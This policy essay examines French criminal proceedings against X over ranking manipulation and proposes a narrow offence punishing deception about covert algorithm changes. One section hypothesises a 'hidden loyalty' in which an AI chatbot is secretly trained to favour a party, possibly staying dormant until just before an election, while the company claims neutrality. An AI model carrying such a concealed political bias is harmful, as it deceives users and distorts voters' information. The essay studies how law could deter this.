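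A legal duty works well as a standard if it governs the ranking itself. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the most powerful digital companies, forbids them to favour their own products in rankings. If a company does so, its ranking counts as distorted under the law, whatever its engineers think. But the rule protects competing businesses, not political candidates, and the European Commission decided in 2024 not to apply it to X.

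The owner's public description is the best standard for a criminal case because it doesn't depend on any idea of neutrality. A company could rank posts by date, by likes or by its chairman's taste, and a court would only have to decide whether it had told the truth. But companies would have a reason to make their descriptions even vaguer, so the standard works only if somebody can make the company answer a precise question.

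### The risk of prosecuting opponents

X says it is resisting "political censorship", and American officials have sided with it. In July 2025 the US State Department's human-rights bureau called the Paris prosecutor an activist and said democracies should let all voices be heard. In April 2026 the Justice Department reportedly made a similar complaint when it refused to help France.

Their concern is reasonable even if the French authorities are acting in good faith. Every feed favours some users over others, so a government that dislikes a platform's owner can always find a skew to investigate. Searches and years of suspicion harm a company even if no court convicts it. A future French government could also use a broad reading of Article 323-2 against platforms that favour its opponents.

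The prosecutor replies that the same law applies to everyone. Her May 2026 statement, which Hendrix reproduces in translation, said the case had begun with reports to the justice system and was meant to uphold the law and protect victims. There is some evidence of equal treatment. In November 2025 her office opened an investigation of TikTok over videos about suicide, and it reportedly listed altering a data-processing system among the suspected offences. A platform that secretly favoured the French government would be a stronger test, but no such case is known.

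The French answer also relies on judicial independence, an argument that is more convincing for judges than for prosecutors. In *Moulin v. France* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that French prosecutors were not independent enough of the government to review a suspect's detention. The justice minister can no longer give them instructions in individual cases but still plays a large part in appointing and disciplining them. Investigating judges, who now control the X case, do not have this problem. They can drop a weak case, but their independence does not make a vague offence clearer.

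France's 2027 presidential election has made the line between opinion and manipulation a campaign issue. In mid-July 2026, Musk wrote on X that Marine Le Pen was France's last hope. 24matins' *Marine Tondelier vise X, Elon Musk riposte sur un ton explosif* (2026) reports that Sébastien Chenu, a vice-president of her party, the National Rally, said Musk was only giving his opinion. Chenu was right about the post, because an endorsement under Musk's own name deceives nobody about whose view it is. But that defence would not cover a secret rule that pushed the endorsement into millions of feeds.

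### Proposals from the campaign and from Parliament

Marine Tondelier, the Green candidate, suggested in August that France should threaten to ban platforms such as X during the presidential campaign if it found interference beforehand. She had in mind both foreign attacks and X's algorithm. Musk responded by demanding that someone silence her for treason, and the exchange revived the debate about X's role in the campaign, according to Journal du Net's *Marine Tondelier propose de menacer d'interdire la plateforme X pendant la présidentielle* (2026).

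Banning the platform would punish millions of users for something its owner did, so it would restrict far more speech than a prosecution would. A ban would also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In April 2025, France's highest administrative court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it blocked TikTok during riots in New Caledonia.

Lafon and colleagues recommend something much closer to a dedicated offence. They want Parliament to clarify Article 323-2 so that prosecutors can more easily use it against "manipulations" by managers on their own platforms. They consider the existing article useful against faulty configuration of algorithms, but think Parliament should write some of the Cour de cassation's case law into it. If Parliament copied the 2020 ruling about people who do not hide deletions from "other users", it would still have to say whether a feed's readers are users.

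The Sénat's *Les zones grises de l'information* (2026), the report's official summary, describes the tampering offence as one of several "leviers à explorer" (levers to explore). X could argue in the current case that an offence senators want to explore and clarify was not clear enough to convict anyone in 2025. Prosecutors could answer that Parliament often clarifies laws that already apply. A new, broader offence could not cover earlier conduct in any case.

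Lafon and colleagues also recommend settlements for companies accused of computer crimes, like those France already uses for corruption. Under a judge's supervision, a company would acknowledge the facts, pay a fine, compensate victims and change its conduct. Such a settlement could correct a feed years before a trial ended. But it might pressure a company to accept a doubtful reading of Article 323-2 that no court had tested.

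Other proposals in the Senate report raise larger free-speech problems than the proposed change to Article 323-2. One would create a publicly funded observatory of independent researchers to watch for manipulation from within France. Before an election, the observatory could urge platforms to change their algorithms or make an offending user invisible. Another proposal would tighten EU guidelines so that platforms might have to suspend their algorithms during a campaign.

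Fabrice Epelboin, who teaches at Sciences Po, attacked the report in Atlantico's *Délit “d’ingérence intérieure”* (2026) as a plan to police private opinion, based on a vague idea of domestic interference. The headline is misleading, since none of the report's 56 recommendations creates an offence of domestic interference. His objection is still serious when applied to the observatory, because a body that asks platforms to hide a user is judging what that user says. It is weaker against an offence covering only how a company describes its own software.

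The government chose a different target. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had said that the penalties for distorting an election did not deter people enough, as LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) reports. The bill his government presented on 22 July, published as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), has three articles:

- a fast civil procedure, available outside elections, against false information that seriously threatens certain national interests
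- an extension of the existing election procedure to local and regional votes
- a rise in the maximum sentence under Article L. 97 of the Electoral Code from one year to three, or six if the offender serves a foreign interest

Both civil procedures would still cover only false or misleading claims of fact. A judge might apply them to a platform that secretly promoted an invented story about a candidate, but not to one that promoted sincere opinions. None of the three articles mentions an owner that changes its own ranking.

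Arcom's new campaign rules leave the same gap. Bador-Fritche (2026), in *Présidentielle 2027*, reports that the most influential political content creators will have to follow broadcasters' rules on pluralism and speaking time. A creator could give every candidate a fair share of a programme, and the platform could still decide which interviews most people saw.

The EU's European Democracy Shield of November 2025, a programme to protect elections, the media and public debate, does not create a criminal offence. The EU could propose one, because its treaties let it set minimum rules on serious cross-border computer crime. In the United States, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly proposed in November 2025 to let people sue platforms whose recommendation algorithms cause physical injury. Their proposal would not cover a ranking change that only boosts political content.

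### A narrower offence

A narrower law could leave the owner's choices alone and punish deception about them. A simple draft might apply to anyone at a large platform or AI company who knows about a material change to its system and who:

- makes a false statement about the change to users or a regulator
- hides the change from a regulator or auditor who is entitled to see it
- destroys records of the change to prevent its discovery

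A change would be material if somebody designed it to give a particular person, organisation or political view a substantial advantage or disadvantage.

The knowledge requirement would protect a press officer who repeats in good faith what the engineers told her. To define false statements, Parliament could borrow the Constitutional Council's definition of false information in election cases, which the government's bill cites. It covers only claims that can be objectively proven false, not opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies or simple exaggerations. The definition would cover "No account gets special treatment", which a settings file can disprove, but not "our feed is fair".

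British law already contains something similar. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a person can go to prison for up to two years for knowingly giving false information to Ofcom, the communications regulator, in response to a formal demand.

### Testing the draft on a spam filter

Suppose a platform tightens its spam filter without announcing it. The engineers targeted fake accounts and repeated links, not a particular person or opinion, so the change is not material. It would remain lawful even if the company wrongly told users that nothing had changed.

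Suppose the filter accidentally hides a small party's posts because its volunteers all share the same link. The managers find out but leave the error in place because they dislike the party, and they tell Arcom that the filter treats every party alike. They deserve the same treatment as managers who planned the effect, but the draft would not cover them because nobody designed the filter to hurt the party. Parliament would have to add that deliberately keeping a known error to hurt a party also counts as a change.

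### A secret boost for a candidate

The draft would cover a manager who doubles a candidate's score and then tells users that the platform treats all candidates alike, but not one who orders the same boost and says nothing, even though voters are equally unaware of it. Protecting editorial choices and routine secrecy requires leaving this gap.

A regulator could narrow the gap by asking every large platform before a campaign whether any rule favours a candidate or party, and requiring a named manager to sign the answer. If one did, the manager would have to disclose it, refuse to answer and risk a fine for the company, or commit a crime by lying. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly certifying a false one. In Europe the Commission should probably ask the question, because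 a separate French duty could conflict with the DSA.

An owner could also help a candidate without naming anyone in the code. If the candidate's supporters argue more than other users, a higher weight on replies will favour them. The draft covers this if the owner raised the weight for that purpose, but prosecutors would need messages or testimony to prove that purpose. If Parliament instead punished any false claim of neutrality by managers who knew that a change had a political effect, the law would also catch honest companies, because experiments would often show that a routine change helps one side.

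### A hidden loyalty in an AI model

A hidden loyalty is a tendency that somebody deliberately builds into an AI model to serve a person or group without users' knowledge. For example, a company might train its chatbot to speak more kindly of the party its owner supports, then publish a document saying it trained the model to be politically neutral. The draft would cover anyone who knew about the training and approved the document.

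The definition of a material change depends on what somebody designed the change to do, so it covers a loyalty that stays inactive until the week before an election. A definition based on measured effects would miss that loyalty. If an employee adds it without the company's knowledge and hides it from auditors, the employee would be guilty and the company would not.

Knowledge is harder to prove when nobody planned the bias. A model can acquire a political tilt from ordinary training text, and a company that avoids testing for one can truthfully say it knows of none. Lafon and colleagues propose offences of negligence for defamation, insults and discrimination by AI systems. Extending that approach to political bias would make prosecution easier, but courts would have to decide how neutral a model should be, and companies could face punishment for engineering mistakes.

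The rule on destroying records also needs a separate law in which Parliament specifies which records companies must keep and for how long. Without one, a company that routinely deletes old settings after 30 days would not break the draft, because it isn't trying to hide anything in particular. Keeping every ranking setting and system prompt for five years would cost little, since these are small text files. Saved versions of large models take up far more space, so the law might require companies to keep only the versions they released to the public, along with records of how they trained them.

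Even a narrow offence would leave prosecutors free to choose their targets. Parliament could require a complaint from an independent regulator first, as South Korea does in competition cases. Until 2018, French prosecutors generally needed a complaint from the tax authorities before they could pursue tax fraud, and critics objected that this let the finance ministry decide who faced trial. The French parliament then required the authorities to refer the most serious cases automatically. A law on covert ranking changes could likewise require a regulator that found a false signed statement to report it, whichever candidate the platform had favoured.
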